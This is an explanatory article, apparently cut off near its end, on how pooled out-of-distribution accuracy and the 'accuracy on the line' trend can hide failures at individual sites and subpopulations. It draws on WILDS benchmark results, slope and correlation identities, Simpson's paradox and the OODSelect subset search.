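# How overall accuracy trends can hide failures at individual sites and in subpopulations

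## What is the overall accuracy trend, and what does it average over?

People train machine-learning models on data from particular places and times, then use them at other places and later times. Researchers call the resulting mismatch in data distribution shift. They usually measure how well a model performs under this shift by its accuracy on a pool of cases from the new sources. Across many models, this accuracy tends to rise with accuracy on data like the training data. Because accuracy on the pool is an average, a model can do tolerably overall but badly at one of the places included.

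In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. They used images from the Functional Map of the World (FMoW) dataset, training the network on those taken before 2013 and testing it on those from 2016 to 2018. Averaged over three training runs, it classified 53.0% of the later images correctly, compared with under 2% for uniform guessing. Its accuracy was 55.4% in Asia, 55.6% in Europe, 55.7% in the Americas and 59.1% in Oceania, but only 32.3% in Africa. On held-out images from before 2013, its accuracy had been higher in Africa (69.1%) than overall (59.7%), so the later weakness there did not show up in tests on older images.

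The failure barely lowers overall accuracy because only about one in nine test images is from Africa, judging by the regional accuracies. If the network had got all of them wrong, its overall accuracy would still have been about 49%.

### The basic terms

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source, such as new cameras or later years. The satellite network's accuracy was 59.7% ID and 53.0% OOD. A site, which benchmark papers call a "domain", is one identifiable source of data, such as a camera location, geographic region or hospital. A subpopulation is a group of cases within or across sites, such as patients with one form of a disease. The same group can be both. Koh and colleagues treat the five FMoW regions as subpopulations because the training data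 includes images from all five and only the years are new, but each region is also a site as defined here.

Pooled accuracy is the share of all test cases that the model classifies correctly. If site $s$ supplies $n_s$ of the $N$ test cases and the model gets a share $a_s$ of them right, then

$$\text{pooled accuracy} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\, a_s ,$$

so each site counts in proportion to its number of cases. The plain mean of the five FMoW regions, which gives each region the same weight, is 51.6%. Even that figure sits nearly twenty points above Africa's.

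Accuracy can differ between sites when a model relies on a spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but elsewhere doesn't predict it or predicts the opposite. Researchers use the term loosely. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gathers definitions from published papers, and a common one is a correlation that holds in training but breaks when the distribution changes. The background of an image is a familiar example, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from it. Suppose a wildlife camera photographs the same clearing for months and most of the animals that cross it are impala. A model can then score well on that camera's pictures by recognising the clearing. At another camera this cue is useless, and if a similar clearing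 there attracts mostly some other species, the model will tend to mislabel those animals as impala.

### Accuracy on the line

Before 2021, theory only loosely constrained how ID and OOD accuracy relate. The standard results bound the difference between them by a measure of the distance between the two data sources. Unless that distance is small, a model with good ID accuracy could have almost any OOD accuracy and still satisfy the bound. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) measured the relationship empirically.

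They trained many models on data from one source, varying the architecture, training set size, optimisation method and random seed. They tested every model on held-out data from that source and on data from a second source, then plotted each model as a point on a scatter plot, with ID performance on the horizontal axis and OOD performance on the vertical. The study covered more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks, and about 100,000 test-set evaluations, including those of snapshots saved during training.

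Before fitting a line they rescaled both axes with the probit transform, the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Accuracy cannot go past 100%, so a straight line in raw accuracies is bound to fail near the ceiling. The transform stretches the scale there. An accuracy of 50% maps to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, which means that the climb from 84% to 97.7% counts for as much as the climb from 50% to 84%. The fitted relation is

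$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx \text{slope}\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + \text{intercept}.$$

For instance, with a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, a model with 84% ID accuracy should reach about 76% OOD, and one with 97.7% should reach about 92%. Both lose accuracy on the new source, but by predictable amounts.

The points fell close to such lines remarkably often. R² measures this closeness as the share of the variation in transformed OOD scores across models that the line explains. It exceeded 0.99 on rebuilt versions of the standard image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which used new test images collected by the original procedure. On FMoW it was 0.984 over 162 models. The fit was weaker on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, where Miller and colleagues had to fit two lines because networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from networks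 trained from scratch. R² was 0.881 for the 66 pretrained networks and 0.536 for the 63 others. The second line leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained, so "on the line" overstates the fit for models trained from scratch. Some of that scatter may be measurement error, since many of the species have ten or fewer pictures in the test set.

This pattern now goes by the paper's title, accuracy on the line. Its authors also offered a toy model in which the line follows from geometry. Take two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, whose examples form round Gaussian clouds with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, in a space of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of unit length has accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sigma)$, so the probit transform of its accuracy is just $\theta^\top\mu/\sigma$. Now shift the data: multiply the centre by $\alpha$ and the spread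 by $\gamma$, and push the centre a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The transformed accuracy becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^\top\Delta .$$

The first term is the old value times a constant, $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the slope of the line. Only the second term can move a model off the line. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any fixed $\theta$, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

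The argument works only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the models can choose $\Delta$ to make the relationship highly non-linear. A spurious correlation plausibly has a similar effect without any adversary. If the models rely on backgrounds, and backgrounds change at a new camera, then the shift is along a direction that the models use.

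### Why the line suggested that robustness follows capability

If ID accuracy stands for capability and OOD accuracy for robustness, the plots can be read as showing that making a model better at the familiar task also makes it more robust. This reading was attractive because the finding was broad. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line and rarely off it. On several of the same shifts, including FMoW, techniques designed to improve robustness had not beaten ordinary training. Miller and colleagues wrote that "improving in-distribution performance reliably improves out-of-distribution performance as well". This reading implies that a practitioner choosing a model for an unknown future source should pick the one with the best ID accuracy.

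Their claims were more hedged than the slogan suggests. They called the practical implications conditional and said that researchers should not work only on ID performance. Some shifts produced no line at all, such as certain kinds of noise added to CIFAR-10 images. They also distinguished two senses of "robustness". A model that moves up the line gains OOD accuracy, while a technique that makes models robust in some further sense should lift them above the line. In 2021 the promising candidate for such a technique was pretraining on broader data, which helped on some shifts but left models on the same line on others.

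The models were mostly convolutional image classifiers, typical of the time. The results are about these models and a particular set of test sets.

### What each score averages over

Three of those test sets come from WILDS and involve real sites. They differ a good deal in what a point on the vertical axis means.

| Dataset and task | Training data | ID test set | OOD test set | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
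| iWildCam: name the species in a camera-trap photograph (182 classes, one of them "empty") | 129,809 images from 243 cameras | 8,154 images from the same cameras on other days | 42,791 images from 48 unseen cameras | Macro F1 |
| FMoW: name the building or land use in a satellite image (62 classes) | 76,863 images from 2002–2013 | 11,327 images from the same years | 22,108 images from 2016–2018, in five regions | Average or worst-region accuracy |
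| Camelyon17: detect tumour in a patch of lymph-node tissue (2 classes) | 302,436 patches from three hospitals | 33,560 patches from the same hospitals | 85,054 patches from one unseen hospital | Average accuracy |

For iWildCam, the vertical axis shows macro F1 instead of accuracy. For each species, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that species that are right, and recall is the share of that species' pictures that the model identifies correctly. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 30% give an F1 of 45%. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of these scores over all classes that occur in the test set. Koh and colleagues chose it because endangered animals are rare in the pictures but matter most to ecologists, while about a third of the photographs show no animal and would dominate a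 pooled accuracy.

Macro F1 gives every species the same weight, but it doesn't weight cameras, because it pools the pictures from all 48 before calculating the score. A camera that sees only common species can therefore fail completely and barely change the score, while a camera that took the only pictures of a rare cat determines that cat's recall by itself. Across the whole dataset of 323 cameras, the number of pictures per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194 and a mean of about 630. In a pooled accuracy, the busiest camera would count about 44 times as much as the median one.

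The results for the benchmark's baseline, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, depend on the choice of score and cameras. Between the ID and the OOD test set, its accuracy fell by only four points, from 75.7% to 71.6%, while its macro F1 fell by sixteen, from 47.0 to 31.0. Koh and colleagues had also set aside 32 other unseen cameras for validation, which means tuning models before the final test. On those cameras, the network had lower accuracy (62.7%) but higher macro F1 (37.4) than on the 48 test cameras, partly because the validation cameras took fewer empty pictures and the two groups did not photograph all the same species.

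Some iWildCam labels are wrong, mostly on empty frames labeled with an animal seen a moment earlier. Miller and colleagues therefore scored models only on frames labeled "empty" and frames where a separate animal detector was at least 95% confident of an animal, which raised R² by a point or two. The published line thus describes macro F1 on a cleaned subset of the 42,791 pictures. It also depends on what counts as familiar data, since an earlier split of the same photographs gave a much weaker link.

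For FMoW, average accuracy is pooled accuracy as defined above, so regions with more images count for more. Worst-region accuracy is the lowest of the five regional figures, usually Africa's. The fit had an R² of at least 0.98 for both measures after the researchers excluded models below 10% accuracy. Worst-region accuracy is much closer to a site-level measure, though each region is itself a large pool, since the underlying collection covers more than 200 countries.

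Camelyon17 has only one unseen hospital in its test set, so its score doesn't average over sites. It averages over 85,054 patches, half with tumour and half without, all from ten slides. The hospital isn't typical, because Koh and colleagues picked the one whose patches looked most unlike the rest. Miller and colleagues found that OOD accuracy on this dataset was too scattered to follow a precise line. With a single test hospital, we can't tell from this plot alone whether accuracy at other hospitals would scatter in the same way.

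Each pooled score is a weighted sum of the accuracies at individual sites. A line through these scores shows how that sum changes as models improve, but not how accuracy changes at each site. The pooled score may be the same whether all forty-eight cameras improve a little or forty improve a lot while eight get worse.

### What later work questioned

The most direct challenges concern spurious correlations. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared models' accuracies on different subpopulations of the same data. When the training data contained a spurious correlation, the plotted accuracies formed a moon shape. On such a curve, the same gain on one subpopulation corresponds to different gains on another depending on the model's current accuracy, so a slope estimated from weak models can be wrong for strong ones.

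*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that the trend can reverse. Its first experiment used Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour gives a misleading hint about the label. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label than the training data. With few wrong labels in training, ID and OOD accuracy rose together across models. With more wrong labels, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the inverse line. The trend also reversed on FMoW, which had one of the cleanest lines in 2021. The reversal depended on models fitting the noisy training labels exactly, and when training stopped earlier, the trend stayed positive.

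These experiments used chosen conditions, and they do not overturn the lines that Miller and colleagues measured. But the conditions are fairly common. Wildlife photographs have both wrong labels and backgrounds that give away the species, and the 2021 filter cleaned only the test pictures, not the training pictures. A large subset can also follow an inverse line while the test set as a whole follows the usual one.

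## How can overall accuracy rise while accuracy at some sites falls?

Pooled accuracy is a weighted sum of the accuracies at each site, so a gain at a large site can outweigh a loss at a small one. Similarly, when researchers fit a line through the accuracies of many models, the line's slope is a weighted mean of the slopes at the individual sites, so a small site can have a negative slope without changing the overall slope much.

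### The slope of a weighted sum

Suppose researchers test the same models at every site. Model $i$ has ID accuracy $x_i$ and accuracy $a_{g,i}$ at site $g$, which supplies a fixed share $w_g$ of the test cases. The shares add up to 1, and the model's pooled accuracy is $P_i=\sum_g w_g a_{g,i}$. If $\bar{x}$ is the mean ID accuracy, the least-squares line through the points $(x_i,P_i)$ has slope

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})\,P_i}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

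Replacing $P_i$ with the sum over sites and changing the order of summation gives

$$b=\sum_g w_g\,\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})\,a_{g,i}}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}=\sum_g w_g\,b_g .$$

Here $b_g$ is the site slope, or how much accuracy at site $g$ changes across models per point of ID accuracy. The identity is algebraic, so it holds even if the points fit a line badly. It requires the same models at every site, fixed shares and untransformed accuracies. It doesn't apply exactly to macro F1 on iWildCam or worst-region accuracy on FMoW, because neither is a sum of site accuracies with fixed weights.

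A site with 2% of the cases has so little effect on the pooled slope that a decline there can go unnoticed. If its slope were −1 instead of 0.7, the pooled slope would drop by only 0.034. But the pooled slope is a weighted mean of the site slopes, so at least one site must have a slope as high as the pooled slope, and overall accuracy can't rise if accuracy falls at every site.

Accuracy can fall at the great majority of sites while overall accuracy rises. If one of 48 cameras took 60% of the pictures and has a slope of 1, and the other 47 each have a slope of −0.5, the pooled slope is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4, even though better models do worse at 47 of the 48 cameras.

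### An example with three sites

In this invented example, a weaker model has 70% ID accuracy and a stronger one has 90%.

| | Share of cases | Weaker model | Stronger model | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 70% | 60% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Site B | 20% | 50% | 58% | 0.40 |
| Site C | 10% | 60% | 44% | −0.80 |
| Pooled accuracy | | 58% | 72% | 0.70 |
| Site-averaged accuracy | | 56.7% | 60.7% | 0.20 |

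By the identity, the pooled slope is 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × (−0.80) = 0.70. Out of 1,000 test cases, the stronger model gets 140 more right at A, 16 more at B and 16 fewer at C. The loss at C cancels the gain at B, leaving a net gain of 140 cases, so pooled accuracy rises by 14 points. Site-averaged accuracy, which counts the three sites equally, rises by only 4 points.

A line can fit the pooled accuracies perfectly even when accuracy falls at some sites. Suppose we add a third model with 80% ID accuracy that scores halfway between the other two at every site. Its pooled accuracy is 65%, so the three points lie on a rising line with an R² of 1. The slope of 0.70 doesn't reveal the problem either, since it could also come from three sites that each have a slope of 0.70.

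### Why a better model might do worse somewhere

The identity still holds if we treat each test case as a site of its own. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) took this approach, plotting the probability that a model classifies a single picture correctly against the model's overall accuracy. For many pictures this probability rose with overall accuracy, but for some it fell. One of these pictures showed a Dalmatian with a football. Only the more accurate models detected the ball, which made them less likely to choose the correct label, "Dalmatian". Label errors and ambiguous pictures explained some of the declines, but not all.

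Kaplun and colleagues then collected 1,000 such images from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Among standard models trained on CIFAR-10, a 20% gain in accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set came with a drop of nearly 20% on these images. Yet on CINIC-10 as a whole, Miller and colleagues had found that accuracy rose with CIFAR-10 accuracy along one of their cleanest lines, with an R² of 0.991 over 949 models. The result shows that a close overall fit can hide a steep decline on some images. It doesn't show how often accuracy falls at whole sites, because Kaplun and colleagues chose the images for this behaviour.

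A spurious correlation can affect a whole subpopulation in this way. If most training pictures of cats are indoors and most of dogs are outdoors, a model that relies on the setting does better on the majority (indoor cats and outdoor dogs) and worse on the minority (outdoor cats and indoor dogs). *Accuracy on the Curve*, which found the moon-shaped plots, also reports that over part of the range, minority accuracy consistently fell as majority accuracy rose.

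In those experiments, both axes of the plot, ID and OOD accuracy, were weighted sums of majority and minority accuracy. The majority made up 90% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data. If majority accuracy rises by 10 points while minority accuracy falls by 5, ID accuracy rises by 8.5 points and OOD accuracy by 2.5. OOD accuracy falls only when minority accuracy drops by more points than majority accuracy gains.

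### Correlations and the probit transform

Researchers often report a correlation instead of a slope. Let $s_g$ be the standard deviation of accuracy at site $g$ across models, $s_P$ that of pooled accuracy, and $r_g$ and $r$ their correlations with ID accuracy. A slope is a correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the identity becomes

$$r=\sum_g w_g\,\frac{s_g}{s_P}\,r_g .$$

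A site's influence on the pooled correlation is proportional to its share of cases times the spread of its accuracy across models. Suppose two sites are equally large. At the first, accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.9 with ID accuracy. At the second, the standard deviation is 2 points and the correlation is −0.9. If the scatter around the two lines is independent, the pooled correlation is about 0.85. It is strongly positive because accuracy varies more at the first site, even though half the cases come from a site where models with higher ID accuracy reliably do worse.

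Pooling also makes the relationship look tighter than it is at any one site, because independent scatter averages out. For example, if 48 equally large and equally variable sites each have a correlation of 0.5, the pooled correlation is about 0.97. ID accuracy then explains 94% of the variation in the pool but only 25% at each site.

After the probit transform, the slope identity is only approximate, because the probit of an average isn't the average of the probits. Two equally large sites with accuracies of 50% and 97.7% have probits of 0 and 2, which average 1, but their pooled accuracy is about 73.9%, which has a probit of 0.64. In the three-site example, the site slopes on the probit scale are 0.78, 0.27 and −0.53. Their weighted mean is 0.54, while the pooled slope is 0.50.

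For small changes, the correct weight for a site is $w_g\,\varphi(z_g)/\varphi(z_P)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_g$ and $z_P$ are the probits of the site's accuracy and the pooled accuracy. The density is highest at zero, the probit of 50%, so a site with accuracy near 50% counts for more than one near 0% or 100%. The weights also change as models improve, so if each site follows a straight line on the probit scale but the slopes differ, the pooled line will usually be slightly curved.

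The transform never changes which of two accuracies is higher. If one model is less accurate than another at every site, its pooled accuracy is also lower, with or without the transform.

### What a rising line can conceal

The sites that make up a rising pooled line may have equal slopes but different levels of accuracy. Suppose accuracy rose from 60% to 80% at site A and from 40% to 60% at a fourth site, D. Both would gain 20 points, and D would stay 20 points behind. *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018) describes an extreme version, in which several groups have flat trend lines at different heights. No trend reverses, but the groups still differ, and the paper's authors recommend separating them. The model with the best ID accuracy is still the right choice for site D, though it may not be good enough.

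If the slopes differ but are all positive, the model becomes more accurate at every site, but some sites fall behind others. Site B is 10 points below A with the weaker model and 22 points below it with the stronger one. People at B still benefit from the upgrade, but much less than one would expect from the pooled slope of 0.70.

Opposite slopes are worse because the usual advice to pick the model with the best ID accuracy is wrong at some sites. Sites A and C both have 60% accuracy with the weaker model, but they are 36 points apart with the stronger one. Accuracy at C falls with the stronger model, so the people there would do better to keep the weaker one.

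Whether two sites have equal slopes depends on the scale. If sites at 50% and 97.7% accuracy both rise by half a unit on the probit scale, they reach about 69% and 99.4%. Their slopes are equal on that scale, but in raw accuracy the first site gains 19 points and the second less than 2. If a site's accuracy falls from one model to another, though, it falls on both scales.

### How this differs from Simpson's paradox

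In Simpson's paradox, a trend that appears within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The three-site example is not Simpson's paradox, because accuracy moves in different directions at different sites and the pooled change reflects the weighted mean of the site changes.

*The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson, 1951) gives an invented medical example. Among men, 4 of 7 untreated patients (57%) and 8 of 13 treated patients (62%) survived. Among women, 2 of 5 untreated patients (40%) and 12 of 27 treated patients (44%) survived. Treated patients survived more often in both sexes, but overall, 6 of 12 untreated patients and 20 of 40 treated patients survived, half of each group. The difference disappears because men, who survived more often than women, made up 7 of the 12 untreated patients but only 13 of the 40 treated ones.

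*When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) attributes the confusion to people treating an overall rate as the simple average of the group rates. In its example, a hospital has death rates of 60% and 20% in two groups of patients, but its overall rate is 50% rather than 40% because the higher-risk group is larger.

Pooled accuracy can also fall while accuracy rises at every site, if the sites' shares of cases change. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 90% to 92% at one hospital and from 60% to 65% at another. If the first hospital supplied 80% of the cases under the old model, pooled accuracy was 84%. If it now supplies only 40%, pooled accuracy is 75.8%, a drop of 8.2 points even though the new model is better at both hospitals. With the old shares, pooled accuracy would have risen to 86.6%.

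If two models are tested on the same cases, one can't be more accurate at every site but less accurate overall. A diagram in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) helps to explain why. It shows each group as an arrow, with successes counted upwards and failures counted across, and the arrows are added to get the combined result. Here, the groups are sites and the successes are correct answers. Two models tested on the same cases have the same total of right and wrong answers at each site, so a model that gets more right at every site must get more right overall. A reversal can happen only if the models were tested on different numbers of cases from the sites.

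That condition also separates Simpson's paradox from a result in Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Across models, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 on all the pictures from one wildlife camera. The correlation was −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 of those pictures, which an algorithm selected to make it as low as possible. Both calculations used the same models and ID accuracies, so the slopes are opposite within one pool.

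Simpson measured association by the odds ratio, which compares the ratio of deaths to survivals with and without treatment. He showed that, trivial cases aside, merging the sexes preserves the odds ratio only if sex is unrelated to survival within each treatment group, or unrelated to treatment among both the survivors and the dead. Equal shares of men in the two treatment groups aren't enough to preserve the odds ratio, though they are enough to preserve a difference between two proportions. The slope identity is therefore exact for raw accuracy. *Parametric collapsibility* draws a similar contrast between odds ratios and relative risks, which are ratios of proportions. The probit transform is non-linear, so it causes the same kind of problem as the odds ratio.

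A genuine Simpson's paradox can also arise on a fixed test set if the plot mixes groups of models that follow different lines. Suppose two networks trained from scratch have ID accuracies of 60% and 70% and OOD accuracies of 40% and 36%, while two pretrained networks have ID accuracies of 80% and 90% and OOD accuracies of 60% and 56%. Within each pair the slope is −0.4, but one line fitted to all four points has a slope of +0.72, because the pretrained networks have higher ID and OOD accuracy. This positive slope is an example of what the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* calls an "illusory association", a link between two attributes that arises because each is associated with a third, in this case pretraining.

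*Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) looks for such reversals by fitting one line to all the data and one to each group, then comparing the sign of the overall slope with the average sign of the group slopes. Fitting separate lines to pretrained and from-scratch networks, as Miller and colleagues did on iWildCam, guards against being misled by such a reversal, but it doesn't separate the cameras. A plot for a single camera, in turn, can still mix two families of models.

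### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of reading a correlation between group averages as a correlation between individuals. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, demonstrated this with the 1930 US census. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country (9.9% against 3.1%), and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was 0.118. But states with a higher percentage of immigrants tended to have a lower percentage of illiterate people, with a correlation of −0.526.

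Robinson gave a formula that connects the two levels. In rearranged form it is

$$r=\eta_X\eta_Y\,r_e+\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w ,$$

where $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_e$ the correlation between area averages and $r_w$ the average correlation within areas. The terms $\eta_X$ and $\eta_Y$ measure how strongly each attribute clusters by area. The area averages alone leave $r_w$ undetermined, so they can't settle what holds for individuals.

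An accuracy plot differs in that its points are models, all tested on the same cases. But inferring a site's trend from the pooled trend requires a similar unsupported assumption.

Robinson also found that correlations became stronger as the areas became larger. The correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate people was 0.773 across 48 states and 0.946 across nine larger divisions. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. Pooling sites can also strengthen a correlation, as in the example of 48 sites, for the related reason that averages hide the variation among the values they combine.

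### How much error can pooled accuracy hide?

High pooled accuracy does limit how badly a model can do at any one site. The pooled error rate $e$ is the weighted sum $\sum_g w_g e_g$ of the site error rates. No term in the sum is negative, so $w_g e_g$ can't exceed $e$, and

$$e_g\le \frac{e}{w_g}.$$

If the pooled error rate is 2%, a site with a tenth of the cases can have an error rate as high as 20%, and a site with a fiftieth of the cases can get every case wrong. These extremes require every error to occur at that one site, so the likely error rate is usually much lower.

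Overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy at one site falls sharply. Suppose overall accuracy rises from 97% to 98%. A site with a tenth of the cases in both periods could have gone from no errors to a 20% error rate if the error rate across the other sites fell from about 3.3% to zero.

The bound is useful only when the pooled error is smaller than the site's share. In the three-site example, the stronger model has a pooled error of 28%, so the bound places no limit on the error at site C. In iWildCam, the median camera took about a thousandth of all the pictures. Pooled accuracy would have to exceed 99.9% to rule out total failure at a camera with that share, far more than the benchmark's baseline reached.

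The same reasoning limits the share of cases that come from sites with high error rates. If the pooled error is 2%, sites with error rates of 20% or more can together supply at most a tenth of the cases. But if a few busy cameras take most of the pictures, that tenth could come from most of the cameras.

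## Do better models do worse on large parts of standard test sets?

Salaudeen and colleagues searched seven standard OOD test sets for groups of cases that follow an inverse line, where models with higher ID accuracy have lower accuracy on the group. They found such groups in all seven, making up 6% to 77% of the cases. These shares are easy to misread because an algorithm picked the cases to produce the pattern, and because a group can follow an inverse line even if better models do no worse on most of its cases.

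### How OODSelect works

The algorithm, OODSelect, uses only the models' ID accuracies and a record of which OOD cases each model got right. It does not need hospital names, patient records or other descriptions of the cases.

To build that record, Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, all on the same ID data. The image models covered more than 35 architectures, from AlexNet to vision transformers, and the text models ranged from BERT to GPT-2. Some started from pretrained weights and others from scratch. The researchers ran each model on every OOD case and set $Z_{ij}=1$ if model $i$ classified case $j$ correctly and $Z_{ij}=0$ otherwise.

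Now let $s_j=1$ for cases in the subset and $s_j=0$ for the rest. Model $i$'s accuracy on the subset is

$$a_i(s)=\frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The task is to choose $S$ cases so that the correlation between $a_i(s)$ and ID accuracy across models is as low as possible, with both accuracies on the probit scale. There are far too many subsets to try them all. Adding one case at a time may also miss the best subset, because the effect of a case depends on which others are already in it. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, and used gradient descent to minimise

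$$\text{corr}\big(\text{ID accuracy},\,a(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the total weight moves away from $S$. Without it, the search could reach a very low correlation by keeping only a few cases. The weights end up close to 0 or 1, which gives a subset of about the intended size. The researchers repeated the search for many sizes, from 10 cases up to the full test set.

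With so many cases to choose from, a search like this could easily overfit to the particular models used. To guard against this, the researchers selected the cases using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and calculated the reported correlations on the last 20%.

### The subsets it found

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse line. The table gives the largest subset they list for each test set. The shares are calculated from the counts because the paper's percentages are slightly inconsistent.

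| OOD test set | Models | All cases | Subset | Share | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any abnormal finding, or none | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| CivilComments: toxic or non-toxic online comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5: tumour or normal tissue | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 |
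| VLCS: photographs of five kinds of object | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4: tumour or normal tissue | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| Terra Incognita: ten kinds of animal at one camera location | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 |
| PACS: sketches of seven kinds of object | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 |

The paper gives two different correlations for the 55,000 X-rays. Its plot shows −0.60, compared with 0.86 for the full set, while its complete list of results gives −0.46 and 0.85. The table uses the list, which covers all seven test sets. The correlation is much more negative for smaller X-ray subsets, at −0.97 for 40,000 images (56% of the full set) and −0.99 for 30,000 (42%).

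The abstract mentions subsets of more than half of the OOD set, but only the X-ray subset in the list is clearly that large. The CivilComments subset might be too, since its correlation is −0.96 at 25,000 comments and 0.98 at 50,000, the next size tried, so the sign changes somewhere in between. PACS is the weakest case, and the researchers warn that a subset this small may be uninformative.

Salaudeen and colleagues did not test iWildCam or FMoW, so none of these shares applies to the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found on those datasets in 2021. The newer Camelyon17 results are not a retest of the 2021 plot either. Judging by the number of patches, neither hospital is the one that WILDS uses as its OOD test set, which may be why hospital 4 shows a nearly perfect line while the 2021 plot shows only scatter.

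The subsets don't correspond to sites either. The X-rays all come from one institution, the Terra Incognita pictures from one camera location, and each set of tissue patches from one hospital. A table of accuracy by hospital wouldn't have revealed these subsets, and they don't show that accuracy fell at any whole hospital.

### How well the result holds up

For a random subset of the same size, 55,000 X-rays, the correlation is 0.84, almost the same as for the full set. The inverse pattern therefore comes from which cases the algorithm picks rather than from the smaller sample size.

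The pattern also carries over to new models. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected cases using some families of architectures and tested other families on those cases, the correlations became weaker but the conclusion held. They show this for the X-rays, where the original effect is strongest. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because new models would not repeat the errors on these cases if those errors were independent noise. But testing held-out models doesn't show why the pattern occurs.

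The results are less reassuring for rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions don't change under this measure, and it is negative for five of the seven subsets in the table, though only −0.28 for hospital 4. But it is +0.28 for hospital 5 and +0.35 for PACS. In those two test sets, a minority of unusual models probably produces the negative slope, while the rest show a slight positive trend. If we apply the threshold of −0.3 to rank correlation, the largest subset at hospital 5 shrinks from 60,000 patches to 15,000, or 10% of the total.

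The researchers also checked whether OODSelect had simply found the hardest cases. For comparison, they took the cases that models misclassify most often and reported correlations near zero that rarely turn negative. That is true of some datasets, but the correlation is −0.44 for the 7,500 most-misclassified X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 most-misclassified patches from hospital 5. Many of the smallest hard subsets have a correlation of exactly zero, presumably because no model gets any of the cases right, so accuracy doesn't vary between models.

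At larger sizes, difficulty can't explain the medical and text results. The 30,000 hardest X-rays have a correlation of +0.26, compared with −0.99 for the 30,000 that OODSelect selected. The 25,000 hardest comments have a correlation of +0.98, compared with −0.96 for the 25,000 selected ones. But on the natural photographs, the two methods produce similar correlations. The 800 hardest VLCS pictures have a correlation of −0.23, compared with −0.33 for the selected ones, and for 2,000 Terra Incognita pictures both correlations are −0.12. Many of the pictures that OODSelect selects from these two datasets may be ones that nearly every model gets wrong.

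The hard images may still be hard for a common reason. In Terra Incognita, the selected bobcats tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded ones are centred and in daylight, like those in the training data. But when the researchers picked the OOD images least similar to the training images, as measured by the image model CLIP, the correlations were often positive, so looking unusual isn't enough to produce an inverse line.

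### Why a large subset can contain few declines

A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. If accuracy on a subset falls almost linearly from 90% to 89% as ID accuracy rises, the correlation is close to −1, even though the model with the highest ID accuracy is only one percentage point worse on the subset than the model with the lowest.

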